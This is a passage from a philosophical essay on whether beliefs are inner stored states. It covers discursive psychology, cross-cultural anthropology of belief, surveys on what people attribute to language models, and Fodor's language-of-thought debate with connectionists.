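Potter and Edwards deny that their approach treats minds as nothing but talk. They write that it "is not to claim that nothing exists under the skull". They say that studying how people describe mental states commits them neither to the existence of such states nor to their non-existence. They add that they can use a word like "mental" themselves without believing that it refers to something inner.

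They call their position methodological relativism. In their analysis, they ignore whether what people say is correct, just as a sociologist can study how people tell stories about poltergeists without believing in poltergeists. In another of their examples, a friend offers to do some shopping for a man whose wife has slipped a disc, and the man replies that they still have two boys at home. His answer gives a reason for refusing that can't offend the friend. Potter and colleagues describe their analysis as agnostic about his real motive, so they do not suggest he was being cunning.

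Potter and Edwards study how people establish one version of a mind as the true one, not what minds are made of. They say that they do not make the stronger claim that talk brings minds into existence, though they suggest that it might fairly describe the work of the philosopher Rom Harré, who also used the name "discursive psychology". If the stronger claim were right, the officer's question might have helped to create the woman's suspicion. On Potter and Edwards's view, the two speakers treat the suspicion as something she already had, and a researcher need not decide whether she did.

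They are not completely neutral, however, because they remark in passing that the idea of referring to internal mental states is "conceptually refutable", even though they see no point in correcting people who talk that way. They also chose a method that leaves out inner states, so it is unsurprising that their results never need to mention them.

### The dispute with Coulter

Like Edwards and Potter, the sociologist Jeff Coulter disliked explaining talk by hidden mental processes, but in *Discourse and mind* (1999) he argued that discursive psychology still contained traces of Cartesianism. He thought Edwards and Potter conceded that there might be an inner realm of the kind Ryle had attacked, because they set inner states aside rather than rejecting them.

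Coulter accused discursive psychologists of confusing two kinds of inquiry. Empirical research can establish what people say, whereas conceptual analysis is meant to clarify what words such as "remember" mean. People sometimes misuse words without anyone correcting them, so a collection of recordings will contain mistakes. Coulter held that we have to separate correct uses from incorrect ones, as Wittgenstein did when he examined the grounds on which we apply mental words. Coulter added that everyday phrases such as "it slipped my mind" are harmless, because we can paraphrase them without committing the speaker to Descartes's picture of the mind.

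Potter and Edwards replied that Coulter had misread them by quoting their summary of other people's views as their own. They said he had also wrongly assumed that they studied only what people say about the mental, when much of their work is about descriptions of events, such as the clipped head. They had set inner states aside partly for tactical reasons, because telling cognitive psychologists that their subject does not exist would make discussion with them harder.

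Potter and Edwards said that they study how people actually use mental words rather than which uses are correct. Therapists and their clients may talk in ways that Coulter would consider confused, but a researcher can describe how the therapy works without correcting anyone. The speakers may themselves be arguing about what counts as correct. Potter and Edwards also doubted that paraphrases are ever quite equivalent. For example, a speaker might say "he changes his mind" or "he is inconsistent" about the same behaviour, but the choice changes how the speaker holds the man responsible.

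Coulter's charge about Descartes is weak, because declining to deny something is not the same as conceding it. A sociologist can study stories about poltergeists without conceding that poltergeists exist. Coulter's point about paraphrase is better. "It slipped my mind" is a slightly better excuse than "I forgot", because it makes the forgetting sound like something that happened to the speaker. Potter and Edwards are right that anyone studying excuses should keep the original words. But both sentences are true exactly when the speaker forgot, so the excuse does not depend on there being a place from which something slipped.

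Talk of beliefs commits us to stored items only if such items must exist for the talk to be true. Studying what people achieve with the talk cannot settle this alone, but recordings can help by showing whether speakers treat a phrase about the mind as a literal description, for instance by drawing conclusions from it about where a thought is. Neither speaker in the helpline call did this.

### Lies and lapses of memory

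An obvious objection to discursive psychology is that we distinguish liars from people who are mistaken. A witness who says "I don't recall" is lying if he does recall. This seems to require a difference between what he says and something else, which we naturally think of as inner.

Potter and Edwards observe that people have public ways of challenging what others say about their own minds, such as pointing out inconsistencies, producing contrary evidence, or suggesting that the speaker has something to gain. This accurately describes how we catch liars, but it does not explain what makes someone a liar. Suppose two witnesses say, in the same words and tone of voice, that they do not recall a telephone call. One has forgotten the call and the other remembers it. Only the second is lying, even though nobody at the hearing can tell the two apart.

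So whether someone remembers something depends on more than what he says about it on one occasion, but it need not depend on a stored item. The liar might tell his wife about the call that evening, and he would not be surprised to find it on his telephone bill. A dispositionalist could say that his remembering consists in a pattern of this kind. The objection therefore works against anyone who thinks remembering is nothing more than talk about it. Potter and Edwards don't say that, but their method gives them no way to say which witness is lying. Neisser, however, argued that Dean was not lying about the September meeting, because the real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean had little reason to invent another.

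Memory researchers made similar complaints when Edwards, Potter and their colleague David Middleton presented the approach to them in 1992. Brown and Reavey report that Alan Baddeley, a leading British memory researcher, found the work potentially interesting but hardly a model of memory. Mahzarin Banaji doubted that it could produce the controlled, repeatable observations science requires. Banaji's standard would also exclude much good historical research, but Baddeley's point is harder to answer. A doctor treating a patient with a head injury needs to know what the patient can remember, whatever the patient is trying to achieve by talking about it.

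Brown and Reavey are sympathetic to discursive psychology but agree that it leaves something out. In their view, its practitioners assume that whatever is not talk must be hidden inside the head, and so they keep the division between inner and outer that they wanted to escape. Coulter makes a similar complaint, but Brown and Reavey draw a different lesson from it. They want psychologists to study how people feel connected to their past, and how relationships, institutions and objects such as diaries help them remember. They argue that survivors of distressing events often feel locked into one version of what happened, rather than free to choose whichever version suits the conversation.

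The approach also explains little about what happens between conversations. A discursive psychologist could describe how Kai's remark about snails teaches a child something and makes Kai sound well informed, but that would not explain why Kai could still state the fact days after reading it.

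## Whether belief and knowledge are cultural categories

Reddy, Ryle and the discursive psychologists all worked mainly with English sentences. Some anthropologists suspect that belief is a local idea, which English-speaking scholars have wrongly applied to everyone else. This suspicion could mean any of three things:

- the words vary: some languages have no word that means what "believe" means;
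- the concepts vary: some people have no idea of belief, under any name;
- the states vary: some people do not have beliefs.

A language can lack a word for something its speakers think about, and people can be in a state that nobody has a concept of. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, but English speakers make plans for it. Sailors with scurvy were short of vitamin C long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. But some states do depend on concepts. For example, nobody can be a bishop in a society that has no concept of a church.

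### Languages said to lack a word for belief

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Nuer, in what is now South Sudan, in the 1930s. In a passage in EWTN's *The Concept of God in African Nuer Religion*, he explains that they often say "God is present" when they face some difficulty. They all take God's existence for granted, so they are not asserting it. He would say that they had faith in God, in the sense of trusting him, but he doubted that their language had a word for "I believe".

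Rodney Needham, an Oxford anthropologist, took up the problem in *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972). Evans-Pritchard had described Nuer religion as an interior state, and Needham wanted to know what state this was. As Cardoso de Oliveira explains in *Os perigos do relativismo*, a review of the book, Needham began by looking for what the English word "belief" refers to. He searched the work of philosophers from Hume to Wittgenstein and found no feature that all beliefs share. Wittgenstein had pointed out that games also have no common feature, only overlapping similarities, but Needham thought belief lacked even those.

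He then asked whether belief is a capacity that all human beings share. Pain and love show in people's faces, gestures and tones of voice. He did not doubt that people everywhere think and imagine, or that they make promises, which social life seems to require. But he thought that belief has no bodily sign, that it is not a distinct kind of consciousness, and that a society could manage without it. He concluded that belief "does not constitute a natural resemblance among men".

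This is a good argument against the idea that believing is a special experience, but Wittgenstein and Ryle had rejected that idea without concluding that anyone lacked beliefs. Suppose a Nuer herdsman leads his cattle to a pool, tells his brother that there is water in it, and is surprised to find it dry. On Ryle's account he believed that there was water in the pool, whether or not he had a word for believing. It is also hard to see how any society could function if its members took nothing to be true. Needham's evidence is therefore about words, and he needed a doubtful assumption about what belief is to draw conclusions from it about whether people have beliefs. Cardoso de Oliveira adds that Needham treated real difficulties of translation as an absolute barrier, and ended up denying that we can understand human experience at all.

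The English word has also changed. Fuchs (2009), in *Bracketing [Belief]*, summarises the work of the historian of religion Wilfred Cantwell Smith, who found that until the seventeenth century people almost always used "believe" with a person as its object. To believe in God was to pledge loyalty to him. Since the eighteenth century the object has almost always been a proposition. If Smith is right, medieval English speakers lacked our word "believe" much as the Nuer did, though they surely had opinions about everyday matters, such as where their sheep were.

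A more cautious version of Needham's thesis is easier to defend. *Belief and religious ‘belief’* (2019) uses a Wittgensteinian account of belief to argue that religious practices may not meet the criteria for attributing beliefs to their participants. This would cast doubt on whether the herdsman's prayers express a belief, but not on whether he has a belief about the pool.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka and her colleagues looked for meanings that every language can express with a word or fixed phrase, and listed about 65. "Know" and "think" are on the list, but "believe" is not. Her method allows a word to have several meanings, so a verb that also means "hear" could still count as a language's word for "know". This makes it easier to defend the claim that every language can express "know", but it also makes it easier for linguists to find the meanings they are looking for.

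Wierzbicka and Needham disagree less than one might expect. Needham accepted that everybody thinks, and Wierzbicka does not claim that every language has a word for "believe". But "think" can mean turning something over in one's mind, as when a woman thinks about her mother, or taking something to be the case, as when she thinks it is Tuesday. The second meaning is close to what philosophers call belief. If every language can express it, then people in all cultures share the philosophers' concept, even if some of their languages have no word for "believe".

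### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

English speakers tend to say that a man thinks Brazil is in South America but believes that Jesus died for our sins. In *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann tested whether speakers of other languages make a similar distinction. They worked in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. For each of the four languages other than English, they consulted native speakers and anthropologists to choose a pair of verbs close to "think" and "believe". In Bislama, the creole spoken in Vanuatu, the verbs were *ting* and *bilif*.

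In the first study, 344 people completed 25 sentences with one verb or the other. Ten sentences were about Christian or Buddhist teachings and 15 were about ordinary facts, such as what someone's father was cooking for dinner. In all five countries, people chose the counterpart of "believe" more often for the religious sentences. The difference was largest in Thailand and smallest in Ghana. In the second study, another 388 people filled the gap with any words they liked, and the same difference appeared in every country.

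The third study, with 328 people, kept the final sentence the same and changed only the story before it. In one story, Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, and in the other, Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. People then chose whether to end the story by saying that she "thinks" or "believes" aspirin is not a cure. They were more likely to choose "believe" for the religious stories everywhere except in rural Ghana, where there was no significant difference. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that many people there may hold religious ideas in a more matter-of-fact way, though they allow that the exception could be an accident of the experiment.

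They also considered whether "believe" simply expresses doubt. If it did, participants should have used it more for obscure facts than for famous ones, but they did not. They also used it for their own religions, and in Ghana and Vanuatu, where nearly all the participants were Christians, they used it even more for Christian teachings than for those of other religions.

These results are good evidence that speakers of five quite different languages mark a similar distinction. They are weaker evidence about concepts, because the choice of verb might reflect the setting rather than the attitude. For example, English speakers call the same animal a pig in the field and pork on the plate. Churches teach people to say "I believe", so mentioning a church may be enough to bring the word to mind. Fuchs notes that missionaries brought the notion of belief to many of the cultures that anthropologists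 study, and *bilif* is plainly an English loan. Church teaching is a less convincing explanation for the results from Thailand, where the participants were Buddhists, or China, where they had no religious affiliation.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues go further and conclude that religious and matter-of-fact beliefs are different attitudes. A study of verbs cannot establish this. That would require evidence about how people reason and act, such as whether Terry gives up her view of aspirin as readily as Kerry when it fails to fit the facts. Even so, both women take it to be true that aspirin is not a cure, so both have a belief in the philosophers' sense. The distinction is between two kinds of belief, so it does not support the idea that some people have no beliefs.

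### Bounded and porous minds

The container view of mind may be particular to some cultures. *Mind* (Luhrmann, 2021) describes the Dinka, with whom Godfrey Lienhardt lived in the late 1940s. Lienhardt wrote that they had no conception of a mind "storing up experiences of the self". What we would call a memory inside a person seemed to them to act on that person from outside. The Iban of Borneo think of the mind as something the body does, not as a container. Iban patients with psychosis may not report the feeling that someone has put a thought into their heads, a common symptom elsewhere.

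Luhrmann calls a mind bounded if people think that its thoughts stay inside it and have no supernatural power. People who think of the mind as porous believe that thoughts can leave it and act on the world, or that a god can speak into it. They might believe, for example, that a neighbour's envy can make them ill. The bounded mind is the usual picture in the United States, but she considers it unusual worldwide. If the mind is porous, the location of its thoughts is less definite, and its owner no longer has sole access to them. But a porous mind is still a container, so these cases challenge the container view less than the Dinka and the Iban do.

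*Sensing the presence of gods and spirits across cultures and faiths* (2021), by Luhrmann, Weisman and colleagues, reports four studies with over 2,000 participants in the same five countries. People who thought of the mind as more porous were more likely to report hearing or feeling the presence of gods and spirits. Such reports were less common in more secular places, including urban China, according to Stanford News (2021), which quotes Weisman describing porosity as "a social-cultural construct".

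The studies support the claim that concepts of mind vary. They also suggest that people's concepts of mind affect what they experience, although experience could instead shape the concepts, since someone who has heard a god's voice has a reason to think that minds are porous. The studies do not show that people with different concepts of mind store information differently.

People do not always think about minds the way they talk about them. The Vezo of Madagascar insist that a child comes to resemble whoever brings her up. But when the anthropologist Rita Astuti told Vezo adults a story about an adopted orphan, they expected the girl to have a body like her birth parents' and opinions like her adoptive parents'. They distinguished between body and mind in their reasoning, though not in their usual talk. Lienhardt's account of the Dinka rests on what they said and did in daily life, and an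 experiment of this kind might have complicated it.

Psychologists test the concept of belief more directly by showing a child that someone has moved a toy while its owner was away, and asking where the owner will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to understand that the owner can be wrong. Luhrmann reports that most children everywhere eventually learn to answer correctly. In parts of the South Pacific, where people say that nobody can know what another person is thinking, children pass such tests later than American children, and some adults never pass. Yet children in such communities are quicker to learn that people can feel things they don't show. The failures may also have more to do with the test than with the concept, since people who have not been to a Western school find it odd when a stranger asks them something the stranger already knows.

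### Knowing without believing

Differences between "know" and "believe" also appear within English. On the traditional analysis, nobody can know something without believing it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, pointed out that philosophers seldom argue for this, and offered five possible counterexamples. In one, a student who has thoroughly learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death panics in the examination and writes 1603, thinking she is only guessing. It seems natural to say she knew the date, but less natural to say she believed it.

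When researchers Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked members of the public about such cases, a fair number agreed that the person knew something without believing it. The researchers' explanation resembles Ryle's view that "know" belongs with words for skills and "believe" with words for habits. The student can produce the right date, but she doesn't tend to rely on it.

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies, which they also took as evidence against the traditional view. They argued that the difference between capacities and tendencies could not explain their results. On their "conviction account", believing something requires mentally assenting to it, but knowing it does not. This would make it easy to say that a chess computer knows the rules of chess but doesn't believe anything about them, because few people imagine a computer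 assenting.

Both sets of studies are about how people apply two words. Perhaps the participants took "believe" to mean something like "be convinced", which is close to the meaning Van Leeuwen and colleagues found in talk about religion. Someone who denies that the student believed the date might still agree that she had it somewhere in her memory, and many philosophers would call that a belief. The results are a reason not to assume that the everyday word and the philosophical one mean the same thing. They do not settle whether a person can know something without being in the state that philosophers call belief.

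### What people ascribe to language models

Surveys about language models suggest a similar pattern. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults without AI expertise to rate how capable such models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). They sorted the items into three groups, following earlier research. The 13 items about perceiving and thinking averaged 4.68, the 12 about emotions and morality 2.63, and the 15 about bodily feelings and impulses 1.66.

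"Knowing things" was in the first group and "holding beliefs" in the second. Among participants who had not watched a video beforehand, knowing ranked third of the 13 items in its group, and believing ranked seventh of 12. The groups averaged 4.58 and 2.48 among those participants, so knowing must have scored above 4.1 and believing below 3.6. People were therefore more willing to say that a language model knows things than that it holds beliefs, although "holding beliefs" may have made them think of religious or political convictions.

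The other participants first watched one of three short videos. One explained that language models predict the next word, another presented them as useful tools, and the third presented them as companions, comparing a conversation with one to talking to a close friend. Only the companion video clearly changed the ratings, raising the average over all 40 items from 2.89 to 3.37. That video mentioned five of the items, including knowing things, but the average for the items it did not mention also rose, from 2.66 to 3.05.

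Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, surveyed 529 people and found no such effect when he varied whether a news story used human or computational metaphors. A few metaphors in a news story may influence people less than a video that calls language models social agents. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

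In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who thought it more conscious did not. People who credited it with more experience, such as emotions, tended to take its advice less. The researchers did not manipulate people's opinions of the model, so the experiment does not show that thinking it intelligent caused people to trust it.

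The surveys are evidence about the words and concepts of the people who answered them, not about whether a language model really has the states they ascribe to it. A five-minute video can change their answers without changing the model.

### From the category to the state

Even if the concept of belief turned out to be a product of European history, beliefs might still be real. The concept of a vitamin comes from early twentieth-century biochemistry, but people needed vitamins long before then. The stars in the constellation Orion, by contrast, are real but lie at very different distances from us, and we group them only because of how they look from Earth. Anthropologists can tell us where a concept came from, but to find out whether belief is more like a vitamin or a constellation, we have to ask whether the reactions we group under it belong together for some reason besides our habit of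 grouping them.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, because a believer must understand that he could be mistaken. If so, people without the concept would have no beliefs. But the herdsman who is surprised by the dry pool, and tells his brother that he was wrong about it, shows that he understands he can be mistaken, whatever words his language has. Davidson's argument is a stronger objection to the claim that infants and animals have beliefs.

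Universal agreement would not prove that beliefs are real either. People everywhere have seen the sun appear to move across the sky, and for most of history they were wrong about what was moving. If every language has a word for "think", we have reason to suspect that the word is useful, and perhaps that it tracks something in human conduct, but we can't tell from this whether a stored item lies behind the conduct. The Dinka way of speaking about memory shows that people can manage without picturing the mind as a store. But a Dinka man who recognises a friend after ten years has still retained something, and how he does so is a question about his brain.

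## The case that beliefs must be inner representations

A person who believes something for ten years must retain something during that time. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the person retains a symbol in the brain, made up of smaller symbols much as a sentence is made up of words. His theory is the best-known form of representationalism, the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. In 1965 he and Chihara had treated beliefs as hidden causes of behaviour, and in much of his later work he tried to say what those causes are.

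### Sentences in the head

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the theory exactly. For each propositional attitude, such as believing or hoping, there is a psychological relation R that belongs to that attitude alone. A person has the attitude to the proposition that P if and only if there is a mental representation such that:

- the person stands in relation R to the representation; and
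- the representation means that P.

On this view, a farmer who believes that it will rain has a symbol in his head that means that it will rain. A farmer who hopes for rain, or fears it, has a symbol with the same meaning but stands in a different relation to it. Philosophers often say that the first farmer has the symbol in his "belief box". A symbol is in the box if the brain uses it in the way characteristic of belief, for instance by combining it with the farmer's desires so that he brings in the hay. The box need not be a place in the brain, just as a librarian can make a book reference-only without moving it to another shelf.

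Supporters of the theory mean its talk of symbols literally. Crane explains in *The Language of Thought* that, on this view, anyone who has a belief has a sentence with that content "written" in their head. A surgeon would not see letters there, just as nobody can see letters on a computer chip that stores a novel.

Fodor's theory keeps the container view's claims about location, separateness and storage. It doesn't require private access, because people can know what they believe without knowing anything about the symbols.

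*The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) describes the hypothesis as a thesis about the structure of mental representations. Someone who thinks beliefs are more like maps than sentences can agree with Fodor that beliefs are inner representations but disagree about their structure.

Fodor wrote that the collapse of everyday psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his three conditions for rescuing everyday psychology. Science would have to recognise states that are true or false (or, like desires, fulfilled or unfulfilled), that cause things, and that mostly obey the generalisations we rely on in daily life.

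### Causing things because of what they mean

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives a typical generalisation of this kind. If someone wants something and believes that a certain action is the only way to get it, then, other things being equal, that person will do it. Fodor's argument from causes starts here:

1. Beliefs help to cause what people do, and what they cause depends on their content. Inga walks to 53rd Street because she believes that the museum is there. If she had believed it was on 52nd Street, she would have gone there instead.
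2. What happens in a brain depends on the physical properties of its parts, not on what those parts are about.
3. If content makes a difference to behaviour, the physical properties of beliefs must therefore vary with their content in a suitable way.
4. Symbols can meet this requirement, because a symbol's structure can reflect its meaning and a machine can respond to the structure.
5. Nobody has a better explanation.
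6. Beliefs are therefore probably relations to symbols of this kind.

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, explain how a machine can do this. The sentence "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" both implies and contains "Mary went to the store", so a machine can draw the conclusion by copying whatever comes after "and", without knowing who Mary is. This method sometimes fails in English, since "the flag is red, white and blue" does not imply that the flag is blue. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that if thought has a language, either it isn't English or the connection between structure and meaning is more complicated than in the languages that logicians design.

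A computer follows such a rule without first consulting another rule about how to apply it, so the theory escapes Ryle's regress. But the theory may leave content with no causal role. On the position described in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015), beliefs cause things through a structure that reflects their content. Similarly, a supermarket till responds to the widths of the stripes on a packet, and it charges for biscuits because somebody assigned those stripes to biscuits. Nobody assigned meanings to the symbols in Inga's brain, so Fodor also had to explain how they got their meanings. He appealed to what causes a symbol to occur, but his answer is still disputed.

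The claim that nobody has a better explanation is the weakest part of the argument. It was more persuasive when the only machines that could draw sensible conclusions used symbols a programmer had given them. Language models now routinely draw such conclusions, and researchers have to find out what the models contain.

### John loves Mary and Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn's other argument concerns the structure of thoughts. They ask us to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. A student could learn from it how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like this. Nobody can say in English that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. (Vocabulary is different, because someone can easily know the word "cat" and not the words "deciduous conifer".)

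They call this feature of language systematicity, and argue that thought has it too:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of thought should explain it.
3. To think something is to have a mental representation with that content.
4. If the two representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, anyone who can form one of them can form the other.
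5. If each representation were a single unit with no parts, it would be a coincidence that people who could form one could form the other.
6. Mental representations therefore have parts, which combine according to rules as words do.

To get from language to thought, the argument also needs the assumption that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it normally conveys. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* makes this assumption explicit. But Fodor and Pylyshyn think that systematicity extends to creatures that don't talk. They would be surprised to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

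Besides having parts, the representation has to record how they fit together. Suppose a man believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. A theorist might represent this as a list of features: John as agent, Bill as agent, Mary as object, Sally as object, loving and hating. But the same list fits the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. The theorist could add a feature for being the agent who loves Mary, and another for every similar case, but would soon need about as many features as there are sentences.

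Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed this argument at connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is not an adequate theory of the mind, but if it explains systematicity by containing sentence-like symbols, it only shows how a brain might implement Fodor's theory and is not an alternative to it.

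This is a strong argument for structure, but the structure need not be that of a sentence. A map that can show a church north of a pub can also show the pub north of the church. Symbols also don't guarantee systematicity, since an engineer could build a symbol-using machine with a rule that allowed "John" only at the beginning of a sentence. Fodor must therefore also assume that the mind's rules are general, and connectionists could make a similar assumption about how networks learn.

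The argument's third step also assumes that thinking involves representations. The connectionists in this debate accepted this, but a dispositionalist need not. Moreover, the argument concerns what people can think, not what they believe. A jealous husband can have the thought that his wife loves John without believing it, so explaining how he forms the thought does not establish what he has stored.

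### Zebras in overcoats

Most people believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, although very few had considered the matter before Dennett mentioned it. If every belief is a relation to a symbol, each of these people should have a symbol with this content in their head. The usual answer is that people store a few beliefs and quickly infer the rest. This works well for the belief that there are fewer than eleven planets, which people can infer from a stored belief about the number of planets. It is less clear what they infer the belief about zebras from, though presumably it follows from scattered knowledge of animals, coats and shops.

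Fodor distinguished between core and derivative cases of belief. Core cases are episodes in a mental process, as when someone thinks about a fact and draws a conclusion from it, and they require a symbol. Derivative cases, such as the belief about zebras, require only a disposition. Fodor's own account is therefore dispositional for the great majority of people's beliefs.

Egan objects that nobody has explained how the two kinds of case are connected, and in particular how a derivative belief could play a part in a mental process. A safari guide who saw a zebra in a tweed coat would be astonished, and we would naturally explain this by saying she believed that zebras did not wear coats. If this belief caused her astonishment, then on Fodor's theory she must have formed the symbol, perhaps just before she was astonished, but we have no reason apart from the theory to think so.

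A disposition to form the belief when asked is also not enough to count as having it. A man who hasn't noticed that his kitchen tap is dripping will believe it is as soon as somebody tells him to listen, but we don't say that he believed it all along. The guide, unlike him, already has all the information she needs, but it is hard to say how quick and easy an inference must be for its conclusion to count as something she already believes.

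### A queen that comes out early

In the 1970s Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because it told opponents they could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no line of the rival program's code had this content. Perhaps the program scored positions higher when its pieces could reach more squares, and a queen in the open can reach many.

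Fodor replied that a computer must explicitly represent the information it works on, such as the positions of the pieces, but not the principles by which it works. If the program never consults a rule about queens, the thought that it should get its queen out early is never an episode in its processing, so his theory requires no symbol for it.

This reply protects the theory, but many ordinary remarks about what people think resemble the designer's remark about the program. For example, a woman may interrupt men far more often than women, and a colleague may say that the woman thinks men have less of interest to tell her. The woman may never have had this thought, and may sincerely deny it, yet the remark may help others predict what she will do. Fodor can say that such remarks are not about beliefs in the strict sense. Dennett instead held that a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation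 of its behaviour assigns to it, a view philosophers call interpretationism. On this view, the program can have the belief even though it lacks a symbol for it.

The chess example is more awkward for Fodor than the one about zebras, because the habit regularly affects how the program plays. But it does not show that a mind could do without symbols altogether, since the program could not have brought its queen out at all without some internal representation of the board.

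### Otto's notebook and Twin Earth

Otto's case raises the opposite problem, because his notebook clearly contains a sentence with the right content. If a belief is a relation to a sentence-like representation that plays the right causal role, Clark and Chalmers seem entitled to ask why it matters that this one is on paper rather than in his brain.

Fodor did not accept that the notebook was part of Otto's mind. He pointed out that the marks in a notebook mean something only because people use them to express their thoughts, whereas thoughts do not get their meaning from anyone's use of them. In his view, a representation that gets its meaning from such use is not mental. The distinction is reasonable, but its importance depends on the unsettled question of how symbols in the brain get their meaning.

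Inga's belief can also combine directly with her other beliefs, unlike Otto's notebook entry. If she hears that 53rd Street is closed to traffic, she may realise at once that she can't take a taxi to the museum door. Otto has to read the address before it can affect any of his conclusions, and by then he has a representation of it in his head as well. Inga has to retrieve the address too, as Clark and Chalmers could reply, but a notebook entry can't take part in inference while it stays on the page.

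The meaning of a symbol may also depend on the believer's surroundings. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a double there who matches them atom for atom (ignoring the water in their bodies). When a woman on Earth says "Water is wet", she expresses a belief that is true if H₂O is wet, whereas her double's belief is true if XYZ is wet. The two beliefs differ in content although their brains are alike, so content does not depend on the brain alone. Fodor accepted this and proposed that psychologists use a second kind of content, called narrow content, which the two women share. It works like a rule that gives one result on Earth and another on Twin Earth. But as Jones and colleagues point out, narrow content seems not to be true or false until someone specifies the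 surroundings, and being true or false was one of Fodor's own conditions for a belief. If ordinary content is what we mean when we talk about beliefs, a complete description of a woman's brain would not be enough to tell us what she believes.

### Networks without separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues agree with Fodor that everyday psychology makes a claim about inner causes, but think that the claim might turn out to be false. They call it propositional modularity. According to this claim, beliefs and other propositional attitudes are:

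- functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be at work while another is idle;
- semantically interpretable, so that we can say what each one is about and use this to predict its effects;
- causes of other propositional attitudes and, in the end, of behaviour.

They illustrate the claim with Inspector Clouseau. The butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reached this conclusion by thinking about the hotel, the train or both. We assume that one of these explanations is true and the others false, even if he has known for weeks that the hotel is closed.

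Most psychological models of memory at the time had this feature. One kind used a diagram with a separate point for each proposition, linked to the concepts involved. Erasing the point for "cats have paws" removes only that proposition. If the point is left in place, a search of the memory might still finish without reaching it.

The small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained to judge 16 propositions stores information about different propositions in the same connection weights. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, and gave one digit to each input unit. When they entered the code for "dogs have fur", the four hidden units took on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and the output unit combined these into the answer "true". The weights on the connections from the input units for "dogs" also helped produce the answer to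 whether dogs have fins, and the weights from the units for "fur" helped produce the answer to whether cats have fur. Changing one of these weights to remove the information about dogs' fur would have disturbed other answers too.

The scattered differences between this network and the one that also learned "fish have eggs" are fairly weak evidence, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that had learned exactly the same propositions would probably have differed too. Better evidence is that every answer from the first network depended on so many of the same weights.

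Fodor suggested another way to put the point. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group with something in common. Many different networks could store this information, but describing their weights would not reveal anything that they all share and other networks lack. A dispositionalist might answer that these networks do have something in common, since they all output "true" when given "dogs have fur", and that this is the kind of similarity that matters.

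Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion that there are no beliefs depends on two conditions. The best theory of human memory must be a network like theirs, in which no unit stands for anything in particular, and the network must be a theory of thinking itself, not just of how the brain carries out the steps of some other theory. They note that if either condition is false, their conditional claim is still true, since logicians count an "if" statement with a false first part as true. Fodor could accept the conditional and argue that because people do have beliefs, human memory does not meet both conditions.

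When a theory turns out to be wrong, we can conclude that the things it describes don't exist, or only that we were wrong about what they are like. Astronomers still believed in planets after learning that Ptolemy was wrong about how they move, but chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning materials were supposed to give off, did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues think that beliefs would be like phlogiston, because nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief to be one. They admit that how much similarity is enough is a matter of judgment. They quote the philosopher William Lycan, who would give up large parts of our ordinary theory of belief and still say that beliefs exist. They reply that by his standard we could also say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

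Critics suggested several places where the beliefs might be, including a hidden code. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory so that nobody looking at the memory would notice the sentence, yet someone who knew the system could delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely. Their argument therefore depends on what researchers find when they look inside networks, as they have since done with language models.

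Other critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12. But the network is in that state only while it is processing the question, and it can be in only one such state at a time. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, and you hold thousands of other beliefs at the same time, even when you aren't thinking about them.

The belief might instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last, and a network can have many at once. Ramsey and colleagues reply that dispositions cannot do what Clouseau's beliefs do. The same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so it makes no sense to say that the one concerning the train was active on Tuesday while the one concerning the hotel was not. This is their best reply, but it relies on cases in which the two reasons are quite different, as they are for Clouseau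 and Alice but not for Schwitzgebel's beer drinker.

### Egan's reply

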